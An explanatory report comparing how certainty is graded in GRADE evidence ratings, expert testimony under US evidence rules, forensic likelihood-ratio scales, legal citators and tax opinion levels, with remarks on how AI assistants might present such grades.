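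In the 2013 study, reliability did not improve when paired raters agreed on a joint grade, but in the CHIMERAS trial, agreement with GRADE rose from 0.38 between individuals to 0.52 between pairs. The averaging formula predicts 0.55 for two raters who start at 0.38, even without discussion, so pairing seems to help mainly because two opinions are steadier than one. Discussion may still catch plain errors, such as a misread confidence interval.

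Adding more raters would help further, but grading takes a long time. Minozzi's assessors took a median of 160 to 481 minutes to grade one network with GRADE, depending on its size and complexity.

Written decision rules can raise agreement much more. Llewellyn, Whittington and colleagues (2015), in *The Use of Bayesian Networks to Assess the Quality of Evidence*, built a checklist and a statistical model that gives each answer a fixed weight and calculates the most probable grade. Two researchers who used the checklist separately on 28 meta-analyses reached a kappa of 0.79, counting near misses as partial agreement.

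The researchers then compared a checklist user who had never applied GRADE with a longtime member of the GRADE Working Group who graded in the usual way. On 15 reviews, kappa was only 0.11. It rose to 0.35 after the researchers changed how the model treated inconsistency and unclear reporting. Even 0.35 may overstate their agreement, because the researchers tested the changes on the same 15 reviews. The interval around it is also very wide.

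The checklist also hid some disagreement between its two users. They rarely agreed on whether the patients and treatments in the trials matched the question, but their final ratings for indirectness were mostly the same because those answers carried little weight in the model.

The expert and the model also differed on problems that were each too small to justify lowering the grade. The expert tended to ignore them, while the model added them up. *GRADE guidelines* (Guyatt, Oxman and colleagues, 2011) allows accumulated limitations to lower a grade, so the model was arguably closer to the guidance than the expert.

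Kamso, Whittle and colleagues (2026), in *A semi-automated approach facilitated the assessment of the certainty of evidence*, report near-perfect agreement between two reviewers (0.96 to 1.00). They wrote rules for study limitations, indirectness and inconsistency, and software used the rules to suggest ratings for 374 comparisons. The reviewers could confirm or change each suggestion, but both saw the same suggestion before they decided. For 292 of the comparisons there was only one study, so there was no inconsistency to judge. The rules also did not cover precision, the domain where Hartling's reviewers had the most trouble.

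Software support doesn't guarantee agreement either. CINeMA is a web application that partly automates the grading of network meta-analyses. When Minozzi's assessors used it, their agreement ranged from 0.73 on one network to 0.02 on the largest and most complex. Agreement between CINeMA and GRADE was perfect on a small network but 0.42 on the largest. *The GRADE Working Group and CINeMA approaches provided inconsistent certainty of evidence* reports a similar conflict over opioids for chronic pain. In the survey by Battain and colleagues, the assessors found CINeMA quick but had trouble following how it reached its conclusions. They found GRADE slow and subjective but clear.

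The GRADE Working Group is nevertheless building decision rules into an official rating tool. *AI-enabled GRADE* (Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) describes these rules, which cover every domain. They should make raters more consistent, but somebody has to choose the cut-offs, and if a cut-off is wrong, everyone who follows it will make the same mistake.

### Early evidence compared with the final result

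To test whether grades predict later results, Gartlehner, Dobrescu and Evans (2015), in *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades*, reconstructed how evidence looked before later trials came in. They took 50 bodies of evidence from Cochrane reviews, each with more than eight randomized trials and a final grade of high. They cut each one off at earlier points, such as after the first four or six trials, which gave them 160 partial bodies of evidence.

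Thirteen professional reviewers graded these without seeing the final result, with two reviewers assigned to each. They worked from a prepared document that gave the pooled estimate, a bias rating for each trial and information about publication bias. Even with identical information, their agreement was 0.56.

Gartlehner and colleagues compared each partial estimate with the full one. They called a partial estimate stable if it was similar in size to the full estimate and its statistical significance had not changed, and they tried three definitions of "similar". In a survey, 208 experts had expected at least 86% of high-grade estimates to stay stable, but 71 to 76% did. The experts had expected at most 33% of lowest-grade estimates to stay stable, but 54% did under the strictest definition. Only the moderate grade matched expectations under all three definitions.

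The C-index was between 0.56 and 0.58, only slightly better than chance (0.5), and the confidence intervals reached down to about that level.

The shortfall at the top of the scale is uncertain because only 17 of the 160 partial bodies of evidence received a high grade. The 71% is 12 of those 17, and a rough 95% interval around it runs from 47% to 87%, which just includes the experts' 86%.

When the researchers chose the expected percentages closest to the observed ones (86%, 71%, 60% and 33%, from the highest grade to the lowest), calibration became satisfactory on two of the three definitions. They made this adjustment after seeing the results, so it shows only that better percentages might exist. Changing the percentages can't improve discrimination, because the estimates stay in the same order.

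A more serious problem is that the study includes only evidence that ended as high grade. It excludes, for example, a drug with promising early trials, conflicting later ones and a low final grade. Early "low" grades in the sample therefore came from questions that later trials answered convincingly, and they probably reflect a shortage of patients more often than biased methods. This would make low-grade evidence look more stable than it usually is and push the C-index toward 0.5. The study suggests that early evidence on a question with a solid final answer is often right despite a poor grade, but it can't show how often poorly graded evidence holds up in general.

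The final grades may not be reliable either. The researchers accepted Cochrane's "high" grades without reassessing them, and the cholera review shows that some of those grades are hard to defend.

### What happened when Cochrane reviews were updated

*High certainty evidence is stable and trustworthy* (2024) examined 150 Cochrane reviews updated with new data between 2016 and 2021. The researchers recorded the original grade for each review's main outcome and checked whether the effect kept its direction and level of statistical significance after the update. This design avoids selecting only evidence that ended with a high grade.

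| Original grade | Reviews | Kept direction and significance |
|---|---|---|
| High | 29 | 93% |
| Moderate | 45 | 76% |
| Low | 48 | 65% |
| Very low | 28 | 75% |

High-certainty estimates also shifted less, typically by about 6%, compared with 12 to 33% at the three lower grades. The shifts followed no consistent order across those three grades.

The percentages correspond to 27, 34, 31 and 21 stable results. Those counts give an AUROC of about 0.60, close to what Gartlehner and colleagues found with a different design. Merging the bottom three grades into "not high" still gives 0.59, so by this measure, distinguishing between moderate, low and very low added almost nothing.

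The number of limitations was more informative. Of the results with no limitations, 93% kept their direction and significance, compared with 75% of those with one limitation, 68% with two and 62% with three. A grade also depends on how severe each limitation is. Reviewers may be better at noticing limitations than at judging how serious they are, although the study did not test this.

The 75% for very low certainty is hard to interpret because a result can count as stable even though nobody has learned whether the treatment works. For example, if three tiny trials find no significant effect on survival and the update adds a fourth tiny trial, the result will probably still be non-significant. This group also had only 28 reviews, so a single result moves the figure by almost four points, and the apparent reversal between low and very low could easily be chance.

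High-certainty reviews may also have had a slight advantage, because estimates have less opportunity to change when there is less new data. Updates typically increased the statistical information in these reviews by about a third, compared with between a third and two thirds at the lower grades. A stable estimate can also be wrong, because new trials with the same flaw as the old ones can repeat the error.

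Other comparisons of Cochrane updates from the same years had mixed results. In 207 pairs of original and updated reviews, low or very low ratings had about twice the odds of later changing as moderate or high ratings. But the average effect shifted by only about 2%, whether the rating had gone up or down.

The best evidence for a four-step scale comes from 82 pairs whose grade stayed the same. The chance that an estimate moved by no more than 10% was roughly 80% at high certainty, 55% at moderate, 35% at low and 15% at very low. This test is closer to GRADE's own definition, which concerns the size of an effect, not its statistical significance. With a stricter 5% limit, the clear difference was between high certainty (53%) and everything else (25%). Choosing pairs with unchanged grades may also exaggerate the pattern, since reviewers are more likely to reconsider a "high" grade if the estimate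 has moved.

### Whether four levels are too many

The case for treating "high" differently from the other grades is fairly strong, but high grades are uncommon. They went to 19% of the updated reviews, 11% of Gartlehner's partial bodies of evidence and 11% of the reviews that Wu's group rated with GRADE. A doctor who uses an AI assistant with GRADE labels will mostly see "moderate", "low" and "very low", and there is only weak evidence that these three grades differ in how well results hold up.

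Using only two levels would remove many close calls and lose little ability to predict whether a result keeps its direction and significance. But it would put a treatment with five good trials and one minor flaw in the same category as a treatment with a single badly run study. Guideline panels have reasons to separate these, for example when deciding whether more research is worth funding. The pattern in the 82 pairs also suggests that the lower grades may help predict how much the size of an effect will change.

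An assistant would do better to keep the four grades but show the number and kind of limitations beside them. Instead of a colored badge, it could report "low certainty because there were few patients and the trials disagree". The doctor would then know that a larger trial might settle the question. If the certainty were low because patients knew which treatment they received, more trials of the same kind wouldn't help.

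About two thirds of the low-certainty results kept their direction and significance after the update, so readers should not take "low certainty" to mean "probably wrong". An assistant that leaves out every low-certainty finding would discard many results that later data support.

### The defense that GRADE offers reasons, not scores

GRADE's supporters can reply that these tests don't measure what the system is meant to do. The GRADE Working Group wrote in *Grading quality of evidence and strength of recommendations* that it aimed to make it easier for users to assess the judgments behind recommendations. Guyatt, Oxman and colleagues wrote that the system "will disappoint those who hope for a framework that eliminates disagreements". They expected reasonable people to disagree often on close calls, and argued that GRADE lets readers see exactly where they disagree.

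Their example is a favorable case for the defense. In five trials of antibiotics for children with ear infections, the drugs caused vomiting, diarrhea or rash in about 43 more children per 1,000. The relative increase was reasonably consistent, but the share of children affected ranged from 1% to 56% across the trials. Most of the events behind the increase came from one trial, which also had the highest risk of bias. The reviewers lowered the grade from high to moderate for inconsistency and wrote down why. A doctor who thinks that only the relative effect matters can see the decision and reject it.

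This reply to the findings on agreement is only partly convincing, because supporters do claim that trained raters can reproduce the grades. The *GRADE Handbook* (Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues, 2013) cites the 2013 reliability study as evidence that training leads to reliable assessments. BMJ Best Practice says that two people might reasonably reach different conclusions about the same evidence, then calls the framework "reproducible" in the next sentence. Both statements are defensible if the steps are reproducible and the grades are not, but most readers will see only the grade.

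The claim that grades are not forecasts has a similar weakness. The BMJ Best Practice page defines them only by how close the true effect is likely to be to the estimate. But many researchers learned an older wording, in which "high" means that further research is unlikely to change the result, and some still use it. *Synergy or Dominance?*, a review of caffeine and carbohydrate in exercise, and *Effects of mindfulness-based digital health interventions on BMI and weight-related behaviours* both define the grades this way.

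The newer wording still implies a forecast. If the true effect is probably close to the estimate, large, well-run trials should usually find a similar effect, and if they don't, the grade was too high.

The evidence better supports the part of the defense about reasons. Hartling's and Llewellyn's groups could both trace their disagreements to particular causes, such as a missing threshold or differing views of unclear reporting, because the raters had judged each domain separately. The steadier fall in stability with each added limitation also suggests that the reasons contain information missing from the final grade. But the defense works only if reviewers record their reasons and readers see them. Readers of the cholera review, for example, can't check its unexplained "high" for Dukoral. If an AI assistant shows a grade without its reasons, its readers can't check that grade either, even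 when the panel explained it fully.

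## How expert witnesses grade their conclusions

An expert witness is someone a court allows to give opinions because of special knowledge, whereas ordinary witnesses mostly describe what they saw. A judge can examine an expert's reasons before jurors hear the conclusion. US federal courts control how much confidence experts express by deciding which opinions to admit. Many forensic scientists, especially in Europe, also use a fixed scale to state how strongly a finding supports one account of events over another.

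### What a judge must find

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), two families blamed a morning-sickness drug for their children's birth defects. The US Supreme Court held that trial judges must check that scientific testimony is reliable before admitting it. It suggested several questions, now known as the Daubert factors:

- Can scientists test the theory or technique, and have they done so?
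- Have other experts reviewed it, for example before publication?
- How often does it give wrong results?
- Do standards govern how experts use it?
- Does the relevant scientific community generally accept it?

The factors are a guide, and a judge may give some more weight than others. In 1999 the Court extended the duty to experts who rely on skill or experience, such as an engineer who inspects a failed tire.

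Federal Rule of Evidence 702 sets out the test that judges now apply. The witness must be qualified, and the side offering the testimony must show that it is more likely than not that:

- the expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury;
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- it comes from reliable principles and methods;
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

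The "more likely than not" standard applies to these four requirements, not to the expert's conclusion. A judge could admit an epidemiologist's opinion that a drug caused perhaps one in five of the injuries among its users, if the method behind it was sound. But a doctor whose method is unreliable should not testify that the drug caused a particular injury, even if the doctor is 99% sure that it did.

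The standard existed before an amendment added it to the text of the rule on December 1, 2023. Capra (2024), a law professor and longtime reporter to the committee that drafts the federal evidence rules, gives the history in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702*. Many judges had treated thin data or a misapplied method as a question of "weight", meaning that the jury should hear the testimony and decide how much to believe it. The amendment makes clear that the judge has to settle those questions first.

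It also changed the fourth requirement. Previously, the expert had to have reliably applied the method, but now the expert's opinion must reflect a reliable application of it. Suppose a firearms examiner carefully compares two cartridge cases by the usual method, then claims to be 100% certain that one gun fired both. The examiner may have done the comparison correctly, but the method doesn't support that much certainty.

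### Overstated conclusions

This small change was a compromise. In 2016 PCAST, a council of scientific advisers to the US president, criticized the scientific basis of several forensic methods. Capra then drafted a clause that would have barred any expert from overstating a conclusion. According to a digest of case law he gave the committee, forensic experts overstated their conclusions in about 25% of reported federal criminal cases (presumably of those with forensic testimony).

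Some committee members thought the existing rule already covered the problem. Others feared endless arguments over words, such as whether an expert on car accidents overstates a conclusion by saying that a driver "definitely" caused a crash. The Justice Department also opposed the clause. The committee rejected it but put a warning about forensic testimony in the amendment's official note.

The note advises forensic experts to avoid claiming absolute certainty, or "a reasonable degree of scientific certainty", if their method is subjective and therefore open to error. It also advises judges to obtain an estimate of the method's error rate where possible.

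Lawyers have long asked experts to testify to "a reasonable degree of certainty", but the phrase has no scientific definition. One examiner might use it for anything above 50% and another for 99%. Capra calls it meaningless and confusing, and in 2016 the National Commission on Forensic Science, a federal advisory body, urged courts and lawyers to abandon it. The note makes an exception where the law requires an opinion to a particular degree of certainty. Some states, for example, expect a doctor in a malpractice case to state the cause of an injury to "a reasonable degree of medical certainty". An AI assistant helping to draft that doctor's report may have to include the phrase.

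Experts also have a commercial reason to sound sure, which works against any voluntary scale for grading certainty. Capra quotes a judge's account of a survey in which 84% of lawyers said the adamancy of an expert's support was important in choosing one, and 64% of experts thought a willingness to draw firm conclusions helped them get hired.

The Justice Department's Uniform Language for Testimony and Reports is a set of documents listing the conclusions that the department's forensic examiners may state. Examiners may not claim a zero error rate or use the phrase "reasonable degree of certainty". They may report a "source identification", but may not claim to have excluded every other possible source. For toolmarks, this conclusion means that the examiner sees "extremely strong support" for a common source and extremely weak support for different sources.

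Capra objects that the language doesn't bind state experts who testify in federal court, that a later administration could withdraw it, and that a defendant has no remedy if an examiner ignores it. He also never understood the difference between a "source identification" and a "match", though officials explained it at four meetings. He drafted the rejected clause, so he is hardly neutral. But his last objection is hard to answer, because the Department acknowledges that "extremely strong support" is the examiner's opinion and has no statistical foundation. The label looks like a grade, but there is no rule for when a finding qualifies for it.

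### The likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio supplies such a rule. It compares two probabilities:

LR = P(E|H1) / P(E|H2)

E is the finding, H1 is one proposition and H2 is the alternative. P(E|H1) is the probability of the finding if H1 is true. Suppose a shoe mark at a burglary has the same tread pattern and some of the same wear as a suspect's shoe. If that shoe made the mark (H1), an examiner might expect to see those features 80% of the time. If another shoe made it (H2), the examiner might expect to see them 0.08% of the time. The ratio of P(E|H1) to P(E|H2) is 0.80 / 0.0008 = 1,000.

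In its *Guideline for Evaluative Reporting in Forensic Science* (2015), the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) gives a verbal scale for these ratios:

| Likelihood ratio | Support for the first proposition relative to the alternative |
|---|---|
| 1 | No support for either over the other |
| 2 to 10 | Weak |
| 10 to 100 | Moderate |
| 100 to 1,000 | Moderately strong |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Strong |
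| 10,000 to 1,000,000 | Very strong |
| 1,000,000 and above | Extremely strong |

Ratios below 1 support the alternative, so 1/1,000 is as strong as 1,000 but in the other direction. Adjacent bands share an endpoint, so the shoe mark, at exactly 1,000, could count as "moderately strong" or "strong". GRADE raters have the same problem with borderline cases.

The ratio does not give the probability that the suspect's shoe made the mark. That also depends on the odds before anyone looked at the shoe. Suppose that, on the other evidence, the suspect is just one of about 10,001 people who could equally well have left the mark. The prior odds are then 1 to 10,000, and Bayes' rule multiplies them by the ratio:

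1/10,000 × 1,000 = 1/10

Odds of 1 to 10 are a probability of 1/11, or about 9%. The probability is this low despite the "strong" support because, among 10,000 other people, about eight would be expected to have shoes that produce the same features. If a witness had already narrowed the field so that the prior odds were 1 to 10, the same finding would raise them to 100 to 1, a probability of about 99%.

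The examiner grades the finding and leaves the verdict to the court because a verdict also depends on the prior odds. Those odds depend on alibis, motives and witnesses, which the examiner has no special skill in judging and is probably better off not knowing about, since they could influence the comparison. An examiner who says that the suspect's shoe "probably" made the mark has assumed some prior odds, usually without stating them. GRADE similarly separates the certainty of evidence from the recommendation. Jurors and judges may still misunderstand the examiner's scale.

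A likelihood ratio also applies to only one pair of propositions. A partial DNA profile may be thousands of times more probable if it came from the defendant than if it came from an unrelated stranger, but only a few times more probable than if it came from the defendant's brother. If the defense changes its account, the examiner must calculate a new ratio. An assistant that reported "strong support" would therefore need to name the alternative it had considered.

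### How often examiners are right

Researchers test examiners with pairs of samples whose true source is known. In *Accuracy and Reliability of Forensic Latent Fingerprint Decisions* (2011), Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues gave 169 fingerprint examiners about 100 pairs each. The examiners wrongly declared a match in 0.1% of the pairs from different fingers and wrongly ruled out a match in 7.5% of the pairs from the same finger. Most of the examiners (85%) wrongly ruled out a match at least once.

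The researchers retested 72 of the examiners about seven months later. The examiners repeated roughly nine in ten of their identifications and exclusions. They repeated none of the four earlier wrong identifications included in the retest, which suggests that a second look can catch many of these errors.

Firearms studies are harder to interpret because examiners answer "inconclusive" so often. *A Study of False-Positive and False-Negative Error Rates in Cartridge Case Comparisons* (Baldwin, Bajic and colleagues, 2014) tested 218 examiners. The last column of the table is a likelihood ratio calculated from the study's counts.

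| Examiner's conclusion | Same gun (1,090 comparisons) | Different guns (2,178 comparisons) | Likelihood ratio for "same gun" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | 1,075 | 22 | 98 |
| Inconclusive | 11 | 735 | 1/33 |
| Elimination | 4 | 1,421 | 1/178 |

The 22 wrong identifications are 1.0% of all comparisons of cartridge cases from different guns. PCAST left out the inconclusive answers and got 1.5%. Some critics would count those answers as mistakes, which would raise the error rate to about 35%.

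The likelihood ratio avoids this argument because it treats "inconclusive" as one more grade and compares how often examiners give it for the same gun and for different guns. In this study, they gave it 33 times as often for different guns, so it was moderate evidence that the guns were different. A juror who heard "inconclusive" would be unlikely to guess that. The figure may not apply elsewhere, since some laboratories don't let examiners eliminate a gun on fine marks alone.

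The first row fits poorly with the Justice Department's wording. An identification in this study had an average ratio of about 98, which is "moderate" on ENFSI's scale, where "extremely strong" begins at a million. The ratio for fingerprints is higher but still far below a million. In a 2025 study of 156 examiners, who compared pairs produced by searches of an automated database, Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues found correct identifications in 62.6% of same-source comparisons and wrong ones in 0.2% of different-source comparisons. That gives a ratio of roughly 300, or "moderately strong".

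These averages mix clear samples with poor ones, so an identification from a very clear print deserves a higher ratio. A single participant also made most of the wrong identifications in the 2025 study. But the examiners in all of these studies volunteered and knew they were being tested, so mistakes could be more common in everyday work. Even so, examiners who claim a ratio in the millions are claiming to be thousands of times more reliable than these averages, and they should have to show it.

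### What happens when the scale gets more steps

Fingerprint examiners in the US traditionally choose among identification, inconclusive and exclusion. In *The Utility of Expanded Conclusion Scales During Latent Print Examinations*, Carter, Vogelsang and colleagues (2020) tested a scale with two extra categories, "support for common source" and "support for different sources". Each examiner made 60 comparisons using one of the two scales.

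The researchers analyzed the answers with signal detection theory, which treats an examiner as having an internal sense of how well two prints correspond. The examiner says "identification" when that sense passes a threshold. Two examiners can be equally good at telling prints apart but set different thresholds, and the more cautious one will make fewer wrong identifications but also fewer correct ones.

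With the longer scale, examiners raised the threshold for "identification". They tended to put their weaker identifications into the new category, "support for common source", together with the inconclusive comparisons that leaned most toward a match.

Suppose examiners identify 60 of 100 same-source pairs on the short scale. On the longer one, they might identify 48 and report "support" for 25, including 12 they used to identify and 13 they used to call inconclusive. Prosecutors would have fewer identifications, but those would probably be less likely to be wrong, and the court would gain some evidence from the 13 pairs that used to be inconclusive. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad a wrong identification is compared with a missed one.

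An error rate measured on the short scale can't be assumed to apply to the long one. Likewise, if a developer added "probably" between an AI assistant's "yes" and "unclear", they would have to measure the accuracy of "yes" again, even if the underlying model had not changed.

### Whether a judged ratio is falsely precise

DNA examiners can base a ratio on population data, but examiners of shoe marks or handwriting often have to estimate at least part of it. Critics object that a number then makes a personal judgment look like a measurement.

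In *R v T* (2010), a murder case, a footwear examiner told the jury that the evidence gave "moderate" support to the claim that the defendant's trainers had made the marks at the scene. The examiner had reached that grade by multiplying values of 5 for the tread pattern, 10 for the size, 2 for the wear and 1 for the damage to get 100, but the report didn't show this calculation. The English Court of Appeal considered the data on how common such shoes were too uncertain for this kind of formula and quashed the conviction.

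Many statisticians and forensic scientists protested. Their main argument, in the joint position statement *Expressing Evaluative Opinions* (2011), was that an examiner can't judge the strength of a match without some idea of how often the features would turn up by chance. Banning the number only hides that estimate. If the examiner in *R v T* had shown the calculation, the defense could have asked where the 5 came from.

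The calculation also lets anyone see how much the estimate matters. The 5 comes from assuming that 20% of the relevant shoes had that tread pattern. At 10%, the ratio would be 200, and at 30% it would be about 67, so a plausible error only moves the finding between "moderate" and "moderately strong".

Lund and Iyer (2017) raise a deeper objection in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*. They argue that jurors following Bayes' rule would use their own likelihood ratios, and that the rule gives no reason to substitute the expert's. They want experts to show how much the ratio changes under different reasonable assumptions. Some defenders of the method, including Taroni and colleagues (2016), argue that a ratio already takes the expert's uncertainty into account, so a range around it makes no sense.

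The defenders are right that using words alone is no more honest than using numbers, but that doesn't show that an examiner's numbers are sound. A range would help a court that cannot otherwise tell a well-founded likelihood ratio of 100 from a guess. The best protection is probably to test examiners on known samples and see whether findings they rate at 100 are about 100 times as common when the first proposition is true as when the second is. Language models make this testing more urgent, since a model can write "a likelihood ratio of 1,000" about anything, with or without data on how common the features are.

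### Where proposed Rule 707 stands

Rule 702 already covers an expert who relies on AI to reach an opinion. It doesn't clearly apply when a party offers an AI system's output without an expert, for example through a police officer who ran a face-recognition search but doesn't know how the software works. The proposed Rule 707 was meant to apply Rule 702's reliability requirements to such output.

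Rule 707 is not in force and won't be soon. The rulemakers published a first version for comment in August 2025. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) lists two hearings and more than 70 written comments. In its official report of May 17, 2026, the committee recommended no action for the time being. It set out a revised draft, agreed that the draft would need a new round of public comment if it went forward, and postponed further study until the fall. The law firm Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee's parent body also declined to act in June.

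The committee met again in Boston on October 15 and opened with a panel on deepfakes, according to Brinsa's *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (2026). LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes the October symposium as an occasion to ask whether the rule is necessary. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that, even if the committee proceeds, no version could take effect for more than three years.

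Most commenters thought that the original term, "machine-generated evidence", was too broad. A few saw no problem to solve yet, but many, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, said that parties already offer AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Critics also worried that the rule would encourage parties to do this. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this". Roth seems to be right, since a rule that adds conditions is unlikely to make such evidence easier to admit, though it might make the evidence look more respectable.

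### What the draft would require of an AI system

Suppose a hospital is defending a malpractice claim, and its lawyer has a records clerk present a printout in which an AI assistant concludes, with "high certainty", that earlier treatment would not have saved the patient. A doctor who gave that opinion would be an expert witness, so the revised Rule 707 would apply. The hospital would have to give the other side reasonable notice and show that the output would help the jury, was based on sufficient data, and came from reliable methods reliably applied to this patient.

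The hospital would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output. In exceptional circumstances the judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests that show a low error rate. The draft note lists questions that a judge would usually consider:

- Do the training data represent the population involved in the case?
- Has anyone validated the system in circumstances similar to the case?
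- What records does the system keep, and can others reproduce or audit the output?
- Have evaluators independent of the developer tested it, and do they and the opposing side have access to it?
- Has the opposing side received enough information about how and why the system works?

The printout's "high certainty" label would not answer any of these questions. A study of how often the assistant's "high certainty" conclusions about similar patients proved correct would help answer several of them. The note says that if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find its method unproven, but an expert can overcome this by describing the system's training and showing that its error rate is low. This exception is sensible for language models because their developers can measure errors far more easily than they can explain a particular answer.

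The draft covers only output that a party offers as evidence at trial. It would not apply when a lawyer asks an assistant to find cases or a doctor consults one before prescribing.

Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026) presents a different solution, proposed by Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt. Witnesses generally can't repeat in court what another person told them, because that is hearsay. Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, so a police officer could not simply testify that ChatGPT had named the culprit. Judges could then use the existing hearsay exceptions to help decide which AI statements to admit. The committee thinks the current hearsay rule probably doesn't cover AI, because the rule's remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine software.

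That difference would remain even after a judge admitted the evidence. A lawyer can ask a human expert why the support is "strong" rather than "moderate", and jurors can watch the expert answer. The lawyer would have to challenge an AI system's output with error data, a rival expert or the system's own inconsistent answers. The draft note therefore suggests that judges consider telling jurors not to assume evidence is reliable simply because a machine produced it.

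## How lawyers state certainty in advice and about authorities

Most legal advice never comes before a judge, so nobody screens it as Rule 702 requires for expert testimony. It also seldom rests on a body of studies. A lawyer may have only one statute and three court decisions to go on, but the client still wants to know how likely a position is to succeed. US tax lawyers answer with standard phrases ranked by certainty. Legal publishers sell services that warn lawyers when later courts have overruled or questioned a case.

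### Four things a lawyer can be unsure of

Suppose an AI assistant tells a lawyer that a landlord who accepted late rent for a year can't evict the tenant for paying late, and cites a decision of the state's highest court. Four things about that answer could be uncertain:

- **Whether the decision exists and is still good law.** The assistant may have invented it, or a later court may have overruled it.
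- **What it holds.** The court may have ruled for the tenant because the landlord had agreed in writing to late payment, and mentioned the year of acceptance only in passing.
- **How a court would apply it.** This lease may say that accepting late rent waives nothing, and perhaps no court in the state has decided whether such a clause works.
- **What facts the parties will prove.** The landlord may testify that he complained every month.

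A label such as "high confidence" on a legal answer could refer to any of four things: whether a cited case exists, whether it supports the point it is cited for, how a judge will rule, or whether the client can prove the facts. A lawyer can usually settle the first by looking the case up and the second by reading it. The third is a prediction, and the fourth depends on witnesses and documents that the assistant has probably never seen.

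The second is easy to miss because the citation looks fine. Legal Tech Monitor's *Filevine Takes on Shepard's and KeyCite* (2026) describes a brief that said a federal appeals court had squarely held that "100% healed" policies violate disability law. The case is real, but the phrase appears only where the plaintiff asks to return to work. In another matter, a lawyer inserted the word "first" into a quotation from a statute and used the altered text to argue that some claims were too late.

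Software that checks for such errors can also flag valid citations as wrong. Judges often "distinguish" an earlier case by explaining why it doesn't apply to the facts before them. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) found that several language models rejected valid citations when the passage they came from distinguished or criticized some other case.

### How reliable citators are

A citator lists the later decisions that mention a case and labels how each one treated it, for example "overruled", "criticized" or "distinguished". The main US services are Shepard's from LexisNexis, KeyCite from Westlaw and BCite from Bloomberg Law. Their editors assign the labels, and colored flags summarize them. A flag is probably the closest thing in law to a published grade, and an AI assistant could report it as it would report a grade.

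Paul Hellyer, a law librarian at William & Mary, tested Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite in a 2018 study. He started with 73 decisions that one federal appeals court published in January 1984, according to Filevine's *Open Letter to Users of Westlaw and LexisNexis* (2026). He collected 357 later citations that at least one service had labeled negative, then read the citing opinions and judged the labels himself. All three services agreed that the treatment was negative for 53 of the citations (15%), and they agreed on the type of negative treatment for only 40 (11%). By Hellyer's count, Shepard's missed or mislabeled 33% of the negative treatments, KeyCite 38% and BCite 72%.

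Some of these errors matter little. LLRX's *Is it a "Good" Case?* (2019), a review of the study, notes that the omissions involved unpublished decisions, which lawyers rely on less. The more worrying errors were in the editors' descriptions. Hellyer's sample included four cases that the US Supreme Court later overruled. Each service mislabeled at least one of them, and one mislabeled three.

The sample leaves out any negative treatment that all three services missed, so the true failure rates could be higher. But the "right" answers are one librarian's readings of citations to one court's old decisions. Hellyer replied that if the disagreements are only matters of opinion, the services are too idiosyncratic to rely on. He classified some citations as ambiguous because reasonable experts might disagree about them. There were apparently 28 of these, since a later research team that excluded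 them was left with 329 citations. None of the services had marked any citation as open to interpretation. Labeling some "disputed" would have been more honest, and an assistant could do so whenever two citators conflict.

The services may have improved since 2018, but the newer comparisons come mostly from companies that sell citators. LexisNexis' *Study Confirms Shepard's Delivers More Citation Research Analysis Than KeyCite* measures how much analysis each service provides, and a longer analysis can still be wrong. Filevine, which sells a rival citator, searched for negative treatment of one New York case and found 28 opinions on Westlaw and 13 on Lexis, with an overlap of about 41%. If that is the share of all the opinions found, the two lists had about 12 in common, because 12 / (28 + 13 − 12) ≈ 41%. Westlaw then missed only about one of the opinions on Lexis, so the result supports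 Filevine's claim that users of either service might miss what the other finds less than it first appears to.

Demir and Canbaz (2026), who are independent researchers, tested several language models on the same task in *Validate Your Authority*, giving them the relevant paragraphs for 239 of Hellyer's citations. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose an acceptable label from five broad categories 79% of the time. But a program that always answered "limited or distinguished" would have scored 65%, since that label was acceptable for 156 of the citations. Gemini also missed about 9 of the 30 treatments that had invalidated a case, which are the ones a lawyer most needs to know about. The models tested are now well behind the leading ones, so these figures probably understate what a new citator could do.

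Another weakness of flagging a whole decision is that one opinion may settle five issues and a later court may reject only one of them. GRADE panels avoid the equivalent problem by rating each outcome separately. Filevine's citator checks whether later opinions conflict with a passage the lawyer highlights, including opinions that never cite the case. However, the company confirmed to Legal Tech Monitor that a lawyer who checks one passage might not learn that a higher court reversed the case on another issue.

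### What tax opinions promise

A client may lose even when the lawyer describes a case accurately and the case is still good law. Tax lawyers have the most developed scale for that risk because tax penalties depend on how well the law supports a position. A taxpayer who substantially understates income tax owes a penalty of 20% of the resulting shortfall. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Substantial understatement of income tax*, the taxpayer generally avoids the penalty if the position has "substantial authority". For a weaker position, the taxpayer can avoid it by disclosing the position on the return, provided the position has a "reasonable basis". Tax shelters face stricter rules.

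The table shows the usual opinion levels, from strongest to weakest.

| Opinion level | Chance of success, according to practitioners | Chance fixed by regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Will | Nearly assured | None |
| Should | About 60% | None |
| More likely than not | Over 50% | Over 50% |
| Substantial authority | About 40% | None, but below "more likely than not" |
| Reasonable basis | 10 to 20%, 20 to 25%, or one in three | None, but below "substantial authority" |

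Most of the practitioners' figures come from the law firm Wood LLP, which puts "reasonable basis" at 20 or 25% in *Should You Get a Tax Opinion Before* and at about one in three in *Why Tax Opinions Are Valuable*. *Ethical Problems for Tax Lawyers* puts it at 10 to 20%, which is Wood LLP's range for "not frivolous", a level below those in the table. A client who reads "reasonable basis" can't tell whether the lawyer means one chance in ten or one in three.

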